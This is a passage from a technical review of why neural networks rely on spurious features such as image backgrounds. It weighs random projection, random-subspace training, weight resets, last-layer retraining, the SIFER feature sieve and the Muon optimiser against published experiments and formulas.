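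They prove a version of this for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features that serve only for memorising. Once logistic regression without a penalty can separate the training examples, it converges to the separating solution with the smallest weights for a given margin. Memorising an example requires larger weights, so the squared size of the weights grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the total number of examples if it uses the core feature. When minority examples are rare enough (about one in 2,000) and the core feature is noisy enough, a model with sufficiently many noise features has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while the error can be below a quarter without any noise features. The limiting solution is also the same whether or not the loss gives extra weight to minority groups,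 which is why reweighting stops working in large models.

The best theoretical argument for a small random projection is that it leaves the network too few inputs to memorise the minority examples. The Waterbirds result fits that argument well, since the best model had 90 random features, fewer than the roughly 240 minority images in the training set. But the benefit depended on reweighting, which needs a group label for every training image. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size on both image datasets. A small model that can't memorise the minority images will get them wrong if they count for little in the loss.

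Randomness may not have contributed much either. The ResNet-10 had all its layers trained and showed the same advantage for small models, so the likely cause is limited capacity. Comparing 90 random features with 90 learned ones on Waterbirds would settle this, but the main experiments don't include that comparison.

### What governs reliance in random-feature models

Bigger random-feature models can rely on a spurious feature even without reweighting or a shortage of data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* calculates how much they do so. Each input has a core part and a spurious part, which are correlated, but the label depends only on the core part. To measure reliance, the paper replaces the core part with an unrelated one, as if pasting a truck over the boat in a photograph, and computes the covariance between the model's output and the original label. The covariance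 is zero if the model ignores the spurious part.

Ordinary linear regression, with more examples than input numbers and no penalty on the weights, on average does not rely on the background, because the core part explains the label and the background adds nothing. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights, does rely on the background. Two moderate weights on correlated features have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight, so the penalty moves some of the weight from the core feature to the spurious one.

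A two-number example makes the dependence explicit. Let the core feature have variance 1 and equal the label, and let the spurious feature have variance $s$ and correlation $\rho$ with it. The paper's formula for the reliance then becomes

$$C=\frac{\tau\rho^2 s}{(1+\tau)(s+\tau)-\rho^2 s},$$

where $\tau$ is the effective strength of the penalty. At $\tau=0$ the reliance is zero. With $\rho=0.9$ and $\tau=0.1$, it is 0.06 if the spurious feature is a third as strong as the core one, 0.20 if they are equally strong and 0.27 if the spurious feature is three times as strong. (A model that used only the spurious feature would score 0.81.) Reliance therefore increases with the strength of the spurious feature and with its correlation with the core one. It also increases with the penalty, up to a point, after which the penalty shrinks the whole output.

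Tuning the penalty in the usual way makes this worse. Under the paper's conditions, the value that minimises error on ordinary test data lies in the range where reliance is positive and still rising. A background that is correlated with the label helps prediction as long as the test data come from the same source as the training data.

The result for random features is bad news for the defence. When a frozen random layer has many more outputs than there are training examples, the model makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the raw inputs, and the equivalent penalty is positive even if the model itself has none. At zero explicit penalty it is

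$$\frac{d}{n}\cdot\frac{\text{nonlinear part of the activation}}{\text{linear part of the activation}},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs, $n$ the number of examples, and the two parts are sums of squared coefficients in a standard expansion of the activation function. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, this is about 0.05 for the tanh function, and simulations found clear reliance on the spurious feature. For an activation function that was very nearly linear it was about 0.005, and reliance almost disappeared. In this setting, then, a wide random layer introduces reliance that plain linear regression on the same inputs would have avoided.

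In an experiment with photographs of boats and trucks, partly whitening the background reduced reliance on it for both linear regression and random features. Whitening changes how strongly the background varies along its main directions, and a random layer has no comparable effect.

An earlier analysis by the same two researchers looked at backgrounds that carry no information about the label at all. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, placed a different frame of random noise around each image, trained a model, and then gave it only the frame. The frame can't predict anything in new data, but a model that has memorised which frame went with which label may still produce the right answer. They show that

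$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{output on the frame},\ \text{label}) \;\le\; \gamma\,\sqrt{\mathcal R}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\text{label})},$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the model's error on new data and $\gamma$ measures how similar a training image and its bare frame look to the model, after discounting what other training images have in common with them. For random features, $\gamma$ settles at a positive constant as the problem grows. A random layer keeps the image and its frame similar, much as the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma would suggest. Better generalisation lowers the bound, and the choice of activation function changes $\gamma$.

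LaBonte and Muthukumar distinguish their work from analyses like these because random-feature models don't learn features in their hidden layers. That limitation makes the results more relevant to the defence, because freezing the first layer was meant to stop it from specialising in the spurious feature. Models whose first layer cannot specialise in any feature still rely on the spurious one, because the output layer can put weight on it.

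Freezing a random layer near the end of a network seems no more promising. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025), in *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, took trained networks, passed their final representations through a fixed random projection and trained a new output layer on the result. Reducing a ResNet-50's representation from 2,048 numbers to 128 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 82.4% to 80.2%. For BERT, a language model, going from 768 to 64 lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. They didn't test spurious features, but if the information needed to separate 100 classes survives the projection, a background feature that dominates the representation should survive too.

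### A random network already prefers simple functions

Part of the defence's appeal is the idea that random weights are neutral. A random layer isn't trained on the data, so it shouldn't favour the background in a photo over the bird. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this by drawing all of a network's weights at random, computing its output on a grid of inputs and measuring the complexity of the resulting pattern. It used three measures, which agreed closely: how quickly the output varies across the grid, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how far a standard algorithm can compress it.

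Networks with ReLU units almost always computed simple, slowly varying functions, at every depth and weight magnitude tested. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units computed much more complex functions as weight magnitude or depth increased. Width did not affect complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are standard in modern image networks, reduced complexity.

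They then tested whether this affects which feature the networks use after training. The inputs were handwritten digits next to a band of colour, and in the training data both the digit and the intensity of the colour matched the target value. The networks had two layers, and the researchers multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant, which acts like scaling up the weights. With small constants, which give simple functions before training, the networks learned the colour more easily. For tanh, Gaussian and sine units, accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate constant and fell at larger ones.

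Training adjusted the weights in these networks, so the experiment doesn't test a frozen layer, but it does suggest that the kind of random layer matters more than its randomness. A layer of ReLU units is itself biased towards simple functions, and other activation functions at the right scale might weaken that bias. Choosing the scale would again require examples in which colour and digit don't match. Eliminating the bias altogether isn't a solution, because a network that Teney and colleagues built with no bias towards low frequencies proved practically useless.

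### Training in a random subspace

Random-subspace training sets the $D$ weights to $\theta=\theta_0+P\varphi$ and adjusts only the $m$ numbers in $\varphi$. Li and colleagues used it to count the adjustable numbers a problem requires. They illustrate the idea with 1,000 weights that must satisfy ten conditions: the first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. The solutions form a 990-dimensional space. A random subspace through the starting point almost certainly contains a solution if it has ten dimensions, but almost certainly doesn't if it has only nine, so they call ten the *intrinsic dimension* of the problem.

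For real tasks, they count a solution as good enough if it reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. By that standard, a convolutional network with 44,426 weights needed about 290 dimensions on MNIST, compared with about 750 for the fully connected network described earlier. Across 20 fully connected networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 24, the number of dimensions needed varied by a factor of only 1.33.

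Using a fixed subspace lowers accuracy on harder tasks. Gressmann and colleagues compared fixed subspaces with ones redrawn at every step, using 250 dimensions in both cases. They measured accuracy on held-out images after 100 passes through the data.

| Network and data | Fixed subspace | Redrawn subspace | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 80.0% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 88.9% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
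| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 21.4% | 43.8% | 52.1% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 37.2% | 54.6% | 81.4% |

A small ResNet trained in 500 dimensions reached 38.3% on CIFAR-10 with a fixed subspace and 58.8% when the subspace was redrawn at each step. Even with two random directions per step, the convolutional network reached 48.2% after 2,000 passes, because the redrawn directions cover much of the weight space over a long run. More directions per step still gave a better final result.

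These studies report accuracy only on data that resemble the training data, so the expected effect on a spurious feature has to be derived from the equations.

### Why a random subspace keeps the order of learning

Suppose a number $r(\theta)$ measures how strongly the network responds to some feature, and let $v$ and $g$ be the gradients of $r$ and of the loss with respect to the weights $\theta$. An ordinary gradient descent step with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g$ and, to first order, changes the response by $-\eta\, v\cdot g$.

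In a random subspace, the gradient with respect to $\varphi$ is $P^\top g$. A step therefore changes the weights by $-\eta PP^\top g$ and the response by

$$-\eta\, v^\top PP^\top g .$$

The columns of $P$ are $m$ random directions of length one. For a single such direction $u$, the matrix $uu^\top$ averages $I/D$, since no direction in weight space is special and the squared components of $u$ add up to 1. Adding up the $m$ columns gives

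$$\mathbb E\big[PP^\top\big]=\frac{m}{D}\,I,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb E\big[-\eta\,v^\top PP^\top g\big]=-\frac{m}{D}\,\eta\,v\cdot g .$$

The factor $m/D$ is the same for every feature. A network that would have learned the background three times as fast as the bird will still do so on average, but it will learn both more slowly. For the MNIST network with 750 of 199,210 dimensions, the first steps make about 266 times less progress, which a larger step size can make up for.

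*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports a slowdown of this kind in small networks that solve differential equations. Training took longer to converge in random subspaces, and the smaller the subspace, the longer it took. But ten dimensions were enough to reach the same final loss as training all 480 weights. The experiment doesn't test the exact ratio.

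An individual draw of $P$ can depart from the average, because a step that follows one feature's gradient along a random direction also moves the other feature a little. Suppose the spurious and core features' directions in weight space are at right angles, and the gradient is three times as strong along the spurious one. The core feature then has about a 35% chance of making more progress than the spurious feature in the first step for $m=1$, 28% for $m=2$, 7% for $m=10$ and less than 0.1% for $m=50$. As with projected inputs, such reversals are likely only when so few dimensions remain that the network could hardly learn the task.

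Redrawing the subspace makes reversals even less likely, because the departures from the average tend to cancel over many steps. The result is ordinary gradient descent with a smaller step and a lot of added noise, which probably explains much of the improvement in accuracy that Gressmann and colleagues found. The more accurate version of random-subspace training should therefore also reproduce the usual order of learning most faithfully.

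The argument applies to early training with plain gradient descent. Adam would adjust its steps for each coordinate of $\varphi$ instead of each original weight, so it could lose any protection it gives weak features, as with rotated inputs.

Later in training, the subspace also limits what the network can represent, and this may well favour the spurious feature. With a fixed subspace of 250 dimensions, the convolutional network in the table reached 89% of its normal accuracy on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR-10. For the MNIST-CIFAR pairs, a subspace of about this size might therefore contain a good classifier for the spurious digits but not for the photographs. Distinguishing cars from trucks is easier than sorting photographs into ten classes, so these exact figures won't apply, but a tight limit on adjustable parameters should generally exclude the more complex feature first.

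### Random masks and chosen subnetworks

A random mask is a cruder restriction than random-subspace training, because it sets a random share of the weights to zero instead of leaving them near their starting values. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) reports a small experiment with masks that supports the defence. It used the "two moons" dataset, in which the two classes form interlocking crescents of points. The horizontal coordinate separates most of the points, and a curved boundary separates all of them. A network with five layers of 500 units learned an almost straight vertical boundary. When random masks kept half the weights in each layer, in both training and testing, the boundary followed the crescents more closely.

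This is one of very few results in which a purely random restriction made a network rely less on an easy feature. But the evidence is a picture of the decision boundary in a problem with two inputs, with no worst-group accuracy and no comparison across many random draws. The result motivated a method that doesn't choose its mask at random.

That method, called PruSC, starts from a network that has already learned the spurious feature. It has four steps:

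1. Sort the training images into eight clusters according to the network's internal representations. In CelebA, these clusters matched gender slightly better than they matched hair colour.
2. Select a smaller training set with equal numbers from each class, including the images that landed in a cluster dominated by another class.
3. Keep the weights fixed and learn which half of them to delete. The loss rewards correct answers, and it also rewards bringing together images of the same class from different clusters and separating images within a cluster.
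4. Train the remaining weights briefly on the smaller set.

The method uses no group labels. It raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 89.7% on CelebA, from 74.9% to 82.5% on Waterbirds, and from 34.4% to 75.1% on a set of skin-lesion photographs where coloured patches appear only next to benign lesions.

Le and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to see where the gain on CelebA came from. Worst-group accuracy was 89.6% with the full method in these runs. It fell to 41.8% when they learned the mask without the term that breaks up the clusters, even though they still trained on the balanced set afterwards. Training the whole network on that set without deleting any weights gave 78.9%, so deleting weights could help or harm depending on which ones were deleted. They didn't test a random mask on CelebA, but a mask chosen only to preserve accuracy and use few weights gave no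 protection, and a random one has no obvious advantage over it.

The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* compares random masks with masks that keep the largest weights, using VGG-16, an image network, on CIFAR-10. Both masks kept 5% of the weights and were applied early, at training pass 4 of 164. The largest-weight mask chosen from a finished network preserved its dominant directions, and the masked network trained well. A random mask disrupted those directions, which is roughly what the defence requires, but the network then learned little more, although it was far from converging. The thesis suggests that the random mask had cut off the flow of signals between layers.

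### Chosen directions in weight space

How the subspace is chosen greatly affects even ordinary accuracy. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) took its directions from the path that the weights followed in an earlier training run. Training in this subspace nearly matched ordinary training and needed about a tenth as many dimensions as a random subspace. The subspace would presumably also contain any spurious features the earlier run had learned, so subspaces should not be judged on efficiency alone.

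Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, use a trained network's likely mistakes to choose directions. Their method, MARLA, gives more weight to held-out examples for which the network assigned a low probability to the correct label. It finds the directions in which the representations of these examples vary most, and learns a correction to the network's output that can use only those directions. A random subspace of the same size would contain the useful directions only by chance. In tests on seven datasets without group labels, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five and was within 0.9 points of the best method on the other two. On intensive-care records, it improved on standard training by 6.1 points.

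The thesis instead blocks the directions that a trained network already uses. It decomposes each of that network's weight matrices into its *singular directions*, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. It stores the top three input directions of every matrix as the columns of $V$, resets the network to new random weights, and trains again while removing those directions from every gradient:

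$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I-VV^\top).$$

It also removes them from the weights, and each new round adds three directions to the list. OrthoP, described earlier, does something similar to the inputs of a single layer, whereas this method acts on every weight matrix.

The test used the MNIST-CIFAR pairs and a four-layer fully connected network. Swapping either the digits or the photographs between the two classes, while keeping the labels, showed which half of the image the network used. In the first rounds, swapping the digits produced almost 100% error, and swapping the photographs changed nothing. In later rounds, the network relied mainly on the photographs. Swapping them produced errors above 60%, while the error from swapped digits fell to around the network's ordinary error on new images.

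In the first round, the first layer's two strongest directions were templates for a 0 and a 1. In later rounds, the strongest directions were finer curves within the digits. The network began using the photographs only after it had used up most of these curves. Its error on new images rose over the rounds because the photographs are harder to classify. As with OrthoP, choosing which network to use would still require knowing which feature is spurious.

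One variation treated all of a matrix's weights as one long list and blocked the corresponding directions in that much larger space. The network then learned almost nothing about the photographs. In a space with so many dimensions, a network can satisfy the restriction with a tiny adjustment and keep using the same feature. A random subspace also ignores the matrix structure, and its directions are chosen without reference to what the network has learned, so there is even less reason to expect it to block a particular feature. Muon, an optimiser that strengthens updates along weaker singular directions, didn't get the network to use the photographs either.

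Choosing the directions well was still not enough in larger networks. The thesis trained groups of ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet pictures and tested how well their combined features could classify CIFAR-100. Groups trained with blocked directions scored 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting weights. Networks in the same group had about equally similar internal representations in both cases. The thesis attributes this to a network's ability to rearrange its units and rebuild the same features along directions that aren't blocked.

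## Re-initialising weights during training

Re-initialisation resets some or all of a network's weights to new random values partway through training, which could undo an early reliance on a spurious feature. A reset frees neurons that have specialised in that feature and can also erase memorised examples. If the network had memorised a photograph of a waterbird on land, it would misclassify the photograph again after the reset, and training on it would again push the network towards the core feature.

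A fully reset network should learn the same spurious feature again if the data and optimiser are unchanged. The theorem about the XOR model supports this, since it holds with high probability over the random starting weights, so almost any new draw leads to the spurious feature. For a reset to help, something else has to change, such as the data or the loss, or part of the network has to keep its old weights.

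### Different starting weights

Shah and colleagues tested whether the starting weights matter, using their synthetic data with one simple feature and many seven-band features. They drew the starting weights of a network with 100 hidden neurons by two standard recipes and multiplied them by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 10. They scored the trained networks by AUC, which is 1 if the outputs separate the two classes perfectly and about 0.5 for guessing. In all eight cases, shuffling the simple feature reduced AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51, while shuffling all the seven-band features left it at 1.00.

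Their ensemble experiments amount to several complete resets run side by side, because each network starts from its own random weights. In one dataset, noise limited the simple feature to at most 75% accuracy, while the seven-band features remained perfectly predictive. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, because every network used the simple feature and made the same mistakes.

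Ensembles did help on a second dataset, which had only five-band features. Single networks reached about 75% because they had few training examples, and ensembles of five and ten networks improved on this by roughly 15% and 20%. The features were equally simple, so networks with different starting weights relied on different ones. New starting weights can therefore change which of several equally simple features a network learns, but they didn't make any network prefer a complex feature to a simple one.

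Starting from weights that aren't random can help more. Shah and colleagues trained a network on data with only seven-band features, then replaced a feature it wasn't using with the simple one and continued training. They also started from weights partway between this network's and random ones. When the starting weights were at least half random, the network ended up using only the simple feature. When they were closer to the trained network's weights, it still relied somewhat on the banded features, but much less than before. Even the fully trained network began to use the simple feature too, perhaps because its training loss was not quite zero. This method needs data with the simple feature removed, so whoever removes it must already know what it is.

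These experiments also bear on random projection, because Shah and colleagues applied a random rotation to their synthetic inputs by default, and the networks still relied entirely on the simple feature. The networks were shallow and the data artificial, but this is close to a direct test of whether mixing the inputs is enough, and it wasn't. (Adam made no difference either, although the rotation may have removed any advantage it would have had in the original coordinates.)

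### Periodic resets and ordinary accuracy

Most research on re-initialisation has measured accuracy on ordinary test images, not reliance on spurious features. The largest comparison is by Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, who trained over 15,000 image classifiers. They divided training into stages and changed the weights between stages, keeping the total amount of training the same. Their main method, Shrink & Perturb, keeps a reduced version of the old weights $\theta$ and adds a small amount of a fresh random draw:

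$$\theta \leftarrow 0.4\,\theta + 0.1\,\theta_{\text{new}} .$$

The table compares it with standard training, both without any other regularisation and with tuned data augmentation, weight decay and learning-rate schedules.

| Dataset | Other regularisation | Standard training | Shrink & Perturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Full | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 55.5% | 63.1% |
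| CIFAR-100 | Full | 77.9% | 77.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | None | 39.6% | 41.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Full | 59.1% | 59.0% |

Resets helped only without other regularisation methods, probably because Shrink & Perturb keeps the weights small, as weight decay does. Resetting all the weights at each stage achieved almost nothing, even when the new network learned to imitate the old one's predictions. This gave 84.0% on CIFAR-10 without other regularisation. The benefit of Shrink & Perturb seems to depend on keeping part of what the network has learned, which may include a spurious feature.

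Resets were much more useful when some of the training labels were wrong. When 40% of Tiny ImageNet's labels were replaced by random ones, combining Shrink & Perturb with imitation of the previous stage raised accuracy by over 15 points, even with full regularisation. Zaidi and colleagues suspect that networks learn mislabelled examples late in training and that each reset interrupts this learning.

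To a network that relies on the background, a minority-group example such as a waterbird on land looks like a mislabelled landbird. A method that discourages the network from fitting exceptions might therefore lower worst-group accuracy, although Zaidi and colleagues didn't measure it.

Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022) offer more evidence for this concern in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*. They marked the 10% of handwritten digits with the smallest margins as difficult and then reset or removed some of a trained network's weights. Accuracy fell more on the difficult digits than on the others. Minority images tend to have small margins too, so a partial reset would probably erase what the network has learned about them first. This would help if the network then learned the core feature from those images in the next round of training, but it might simply memorise them again.

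Zhou and colleagues' method repeatedly resets the later layers and keeps the early ones. On a set of flower photographs with few examples per class, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 70.9%, compared with 66.9% for a network trained equally long without resets. Resetting the early layers instead gave worse results than no resets. Zhou and colleagues deliberately favoured simple, general features to reduce overfitting, which is almost the opposite of what a defence against simplicity bias aims to do.

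They attribute the improvement to repeated training under varied conditions. In one test, they froze the later layers at random weights and trained only the early layers and the output layer. Accuracy still rose substantially when they redrew the frozen weights each round, but much less when they reused the same ones. They conclude that retraining strengthens features that remain useful whatever the random weights are. An image background that predicts 95% of the labels would remain useful in every round, so retraining should strengthen it too. Their other experiments concern artificial languages that networks develop to describe objects, and don't involve spurious features either.

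In *The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alabdulmohsin, Maennel and Keysers (2021) retrain a network in rounds, keeping one more block of layers each time. In each round, they keep the lowest blocks, rescale those weights to their original size, reset all the layers above and train the whole network again. Across 12 image datasets, this often gave better accuracy than other kinds of reset.

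In a small synthetic experiment, resetting weights reduced overfitting to noise. Each of the 256 training examples had 128 numbers, three that encoded the label and 125 that were noise. A standard network fitted all the training examples but scored 50.7% on new ones. The layer-wise method scored 72.3%, and resetting a random subset of the weights in each round scored 72.9%. The noise predicts the training labels only by coincidence, and the network can fit different coincidences in each round. A spurious feature is consistent throughout the training data, so repeated resets can't remove it in the same way.

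### The primacy bias

Resets have a clearer benefit in reinforcement learning, where an agent collects its own training data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) use the term *primacy bias* for an agent's tendency to overfit its early experience and then fail to learn from later experience. In an extreme demonstration, they took an agent learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run and updated it 100,000 times on its first 100 data points before normal training began. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

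In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent that updated its weights nine times per step, and it performed badly. They then gave its stored experience to a freshly initialised agent, which learned quickly. This showed that the data had been good enough and that the first agent's weights had prevented it from learning from the data.

The remedy is to reset the last few layers periodically (or the whole network, if it is small) while keeping the stored experience. With resets, one agent's score on simulated robot tasks, averaged over the middle half of the results, rose from 501 to 656, and that of another agent, which learned from images, rose from 569 to 762. Resets made little difference on tasks where the agent was already succeeding.

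This is good evidence that a network's own history can leave it stuck, which the case for re-initialisation requires. But the reset agent starts with a large store of experience that the first agent didn't have at the beginning, and it collects better data as it improves. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied the store at each reset, performance suffered badly. A classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs has no such advantage after a reset. The experiments also measured rewards, not reliance on a spurious feature, so they support the argument only by analogy.

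### Retraining the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) resets only the output layer and also changes the data. It trains a network in the usual way, freezes the hidden layers, and trains a new linear output layer on data in which every group is equally common. In balanced data the background no longer predicts the bird, so using it doesn't help the new layer classify the bird. Qiu and colleagues found that in their networks such retraining greatly reduced the output weights on neurons for the spurious feature relative to those for the core feature.

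*BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) provides the closest test of what happens without the balanced data. The researchers began with a ResNet-18 trained to classify hair colour in CelebA, using a method that relies on group labels to improve performance on the worst group. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.3%. They froze the hidden layers and trained a new output layer on the original, unbalanced data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as the 40.0% they report for standard training.

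The objection to re-initialisation holds in this experiment. A new output layer trained on the original data again relied on the spurious feature, even though the hidden layers came from a much more robust network. Those layers still encoded gender, which a separate classifier could identify from them with 92.5% accuracy. Deng and colleagues then added a training penalty on the distance between the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour. This raised the worst-group accuracy of a new output layer to 64.1% and lowered accuracy at identifying gender to 72.2%, but the penalty requires gender labels for the training images.

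DFR needs group labels too, though only for the smaller set of images used in retraining. Some newer methods don't need them. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) selects retraining examples by the network's loss on them, and chooses between models by their worst accuracy across automatically inferred subsets of the data. *NeuronTune* (2025) compares neurons' activations on correctly and incorrectly classified examples, and suppresses the neurons that appear to reflect the spurious feature. Both use the network's mistakes in place of group labels, so they would need other images if the network had memorised its training images and made few mistakes on them.

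DFR also assumes that the hidden layers have learned the core feature, because a new output layer can't use a feature that the layers below it don't represent. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that this assumption has lacked a theoretical justification, and in their XOR model it fails when minority examples become vanishingly rare. A network may also learn the core feature but lose it in later layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore train the new classifier on selected features from all the layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

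### Which layers to reset

If a single layer made a network rely on a spurious feature, resetting that layer might be enough to remove the reliance. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* tested whether one layer is responsible by training pairs of networks in parallel, one on clean data and one on skewed data with a spurious feature. It divided each network into six blocks and built hybrids that shared some blocks with one network and trained the rest on the other kind of data. Comparing these networks made it possible to measure how much of the extra error came from each block.

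No single block explained all of the extra error from training on skewed data. In one experiment, where the spurious feature was a digit blended into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph, training one block on clean data and the rest on skewed data removed at most 76% of the extra error. Training one block on skewed data and the rest on clean data caused at most 10% of it. The interaction between blocks therefore matters a good deal.

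The location also varied between datasets and types of network. For the digit watermark, a small vision transformer picked up about 80% of its reliance on the spurious feature in the second and third blocks. For gender in CelebA, all four types of network picked up most of their reliance in the fifth block. A fixed rule of resetting only the later layers could therefore erase the encoding of gender but preserve that of the watermark. The study didn't test resets, but it found that its measurements helped predict which layers were worth freezing or training at a different speed. The measurements require clean data, and anyone with enough of it can train on it directly.

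The hybrids also help explain the results on last-layer retraining. When the hidden layers came from a network trained on skewed data and only the output layer learned from clean data, between 67% and 88% of the extra error disappeared, depending on the dataset and network. The rest remained because the hidden layers had lost information about the core feature. The opposite hybrid, with hidden layers trained on clean data and an output layer trained on skewed data, removed over 99% of the extra error on Waterbirds. An output layer trained on skewed data does little harm if the layers below it haven't learned to encode the background. However, Deng and colleagues found that a network can encode the spurious feature and still have high worst-group accuracy.

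### The feature sieve

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks Using a Feature Sieve*, change the loss so that the network cannot simply relearn what it has forgotten. Their method, SIFER, assumes that simple features are the ones a network can already use in its early layers. It works as follows:

1. Attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer of the main network.
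2. On each batch, train the main network to predict the labels, and train the auxiliary network to predict them from the intermediate layer's output.
3. At regular intervals, from every 10 to every 90 batches, add a *forgetting loss* that is lowest when the auxiliary network gives all the classes equal probability. Keep the auxiliary network fixed for this loss, and let it change only the main network's layers below the point of attachment.
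4. Choose the auxiliary network's position and size, the interval and the strength of each loss by accuracy on validation images.

The forgetting loss for $n$ classes is

$$\mathcal L_f=-\frac1n\sum_{c=1}^{n}\log p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the auxiliary network gives to class $c$. To reduce this loss, the early layers have to remove whatever the auxiliary network was using. The later layers must then rely on features that take more computation to extract.

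Tiwari and Shenoy tested SIFER on Biased Activity Recognition (BAR), a set of photographs of six human activities. Each activity has a typical background in the training images, such as rocks for climbing, and a different one in the test images, such as ice. They also trained networks on nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs and tested them on ImageNet-A, photographs that earlier ImageNet models had misclassified.

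| Test | Validation images | Standard training | Best earlier method listed | SIFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | Unusual backgrounds | 51.9% | 69.9% | 72.1% |
| BAR | Typical backgrounds | 35.3% | 64.4% | 65.8% |
| ImageNet-A | Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 24.9% | 36.0% | 40.0% |

The second and third rows are encouraging because the validation images didn't reveal the spurious feature. But SIFER started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and much of its improvement over 35.3% may come from those weights rather than the sieve. Ordinary training on BAR reached 60.9% after self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels.

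Experiments with coloured digits show that the validation images can strongly affect what SIFER erases. Colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly during training. When the validation images had random colours, the trained network was 99.5% accurate on digits with random colours, compared with 57.0% for standard training. When the validation images had random digits instead, the network relied on colour and did no better than guessing on images with random colours.

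Erasing a spurious feature doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the core one. On the MNIST-CIFAR pairs, again with validation images chosen to favour the photographs, SIFER stopped the network from using the digits. But the network classified only 62.4% of the pairs correctly from the photographs, compared with 58.1% after standard training. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% when trained on photographs alone.

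### Comparison with random projection

Random projection changes the space in which training searches for good weights, while re-initialisation changes where that search starts. But by the rotation argument, randomly rotating the inputs of a fully connected network trained by gradient descent amounts to redrawing the first layer's starting weights, so there is no reason to expect one to work where the other fails.

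The methods differ once the projection discards dimensions. A reset leaves the strengths of the features in the data unchanged, so a spurious feature that is three times as strong as the core one remains so in every round. A projection to very few dimensions occasionally makes the core feature the stronger of the two, but it also discards most of the input. Random-subspace training can make the core feature impossible to represent, whereas a reset does not change what the network can represent. If the network had enough capacity to learn the core feature at the start, a failure to learn it after a reset is not due to lack of capacity.

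Neither method identifies which feature is spurious, so picking the best of many resets requires minority examples, as does picking the best of many projections. *Debiasing surgeon* (2024) describes earlier work showing that one can in principle select, before training begins, parts of a network that avoid the biased feature. This requires deliberately choosing among the random weights, which redrawing them doesn't do.

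A reset may be more useful when combined with a method that stops the network from relearning the same feature. The experiment that blocked a trained network's dominant directions combined the two, using new random weights in every round. Random convolutions could do the same for colour and texture. The reset would erase filters that had specialised in those properties, and the constantly changing colours would discourage new filters from doing so. Nobody appears to have tested resets with random convolutions on data with a known spurious feature.

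## Changing the optimiser, the loss or the data

Random projection changes a network's inputs or restricts its weights but leaves the rest of training unchanged. Other remedies change the optimiser, the loss or the mix of training examples. Several of these address the early advantage some features have in training more directly than random projection can.

### How Muon evens out the growth of features

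Muon is an optimiser that treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole, where Adam treats it as a list of separate numbers. One can write any such gradient as

$$G=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\dots,$$

where the $v_i$ are orthogonal input directions of length one, the $u_i$ are orthogonal output directions of length one, and the *singular values* $\sigma_i$ measure how hard the gradient pushes along each pair. Gradient descent moves the weights by $-\eta G$, so it moves furthest along the pair with the largest singular value. Muon sets every non-zero singular value to 1 and moves equally far along all the pairs. In practice it works on a running average of recent gradients and only approximates this result, because an exact decomposition at every step would take too long.

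Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, derived the effect on a linear model with squared-error loss, using a version of Muon without the running average. Starting from zero, the weight along direction $i$ after $t$ steps is

$$w_i^*\left(1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\right)\ \text{with gradient descent},\qquad \min(\eta t,\; w_i^*)\ \text{with Muon},$$

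where $w_i^*$ and $\lambda_i$ have the same meaning as in Wadia and colleagues' formula. Muon's speed does not depend on $\lambda_i$.

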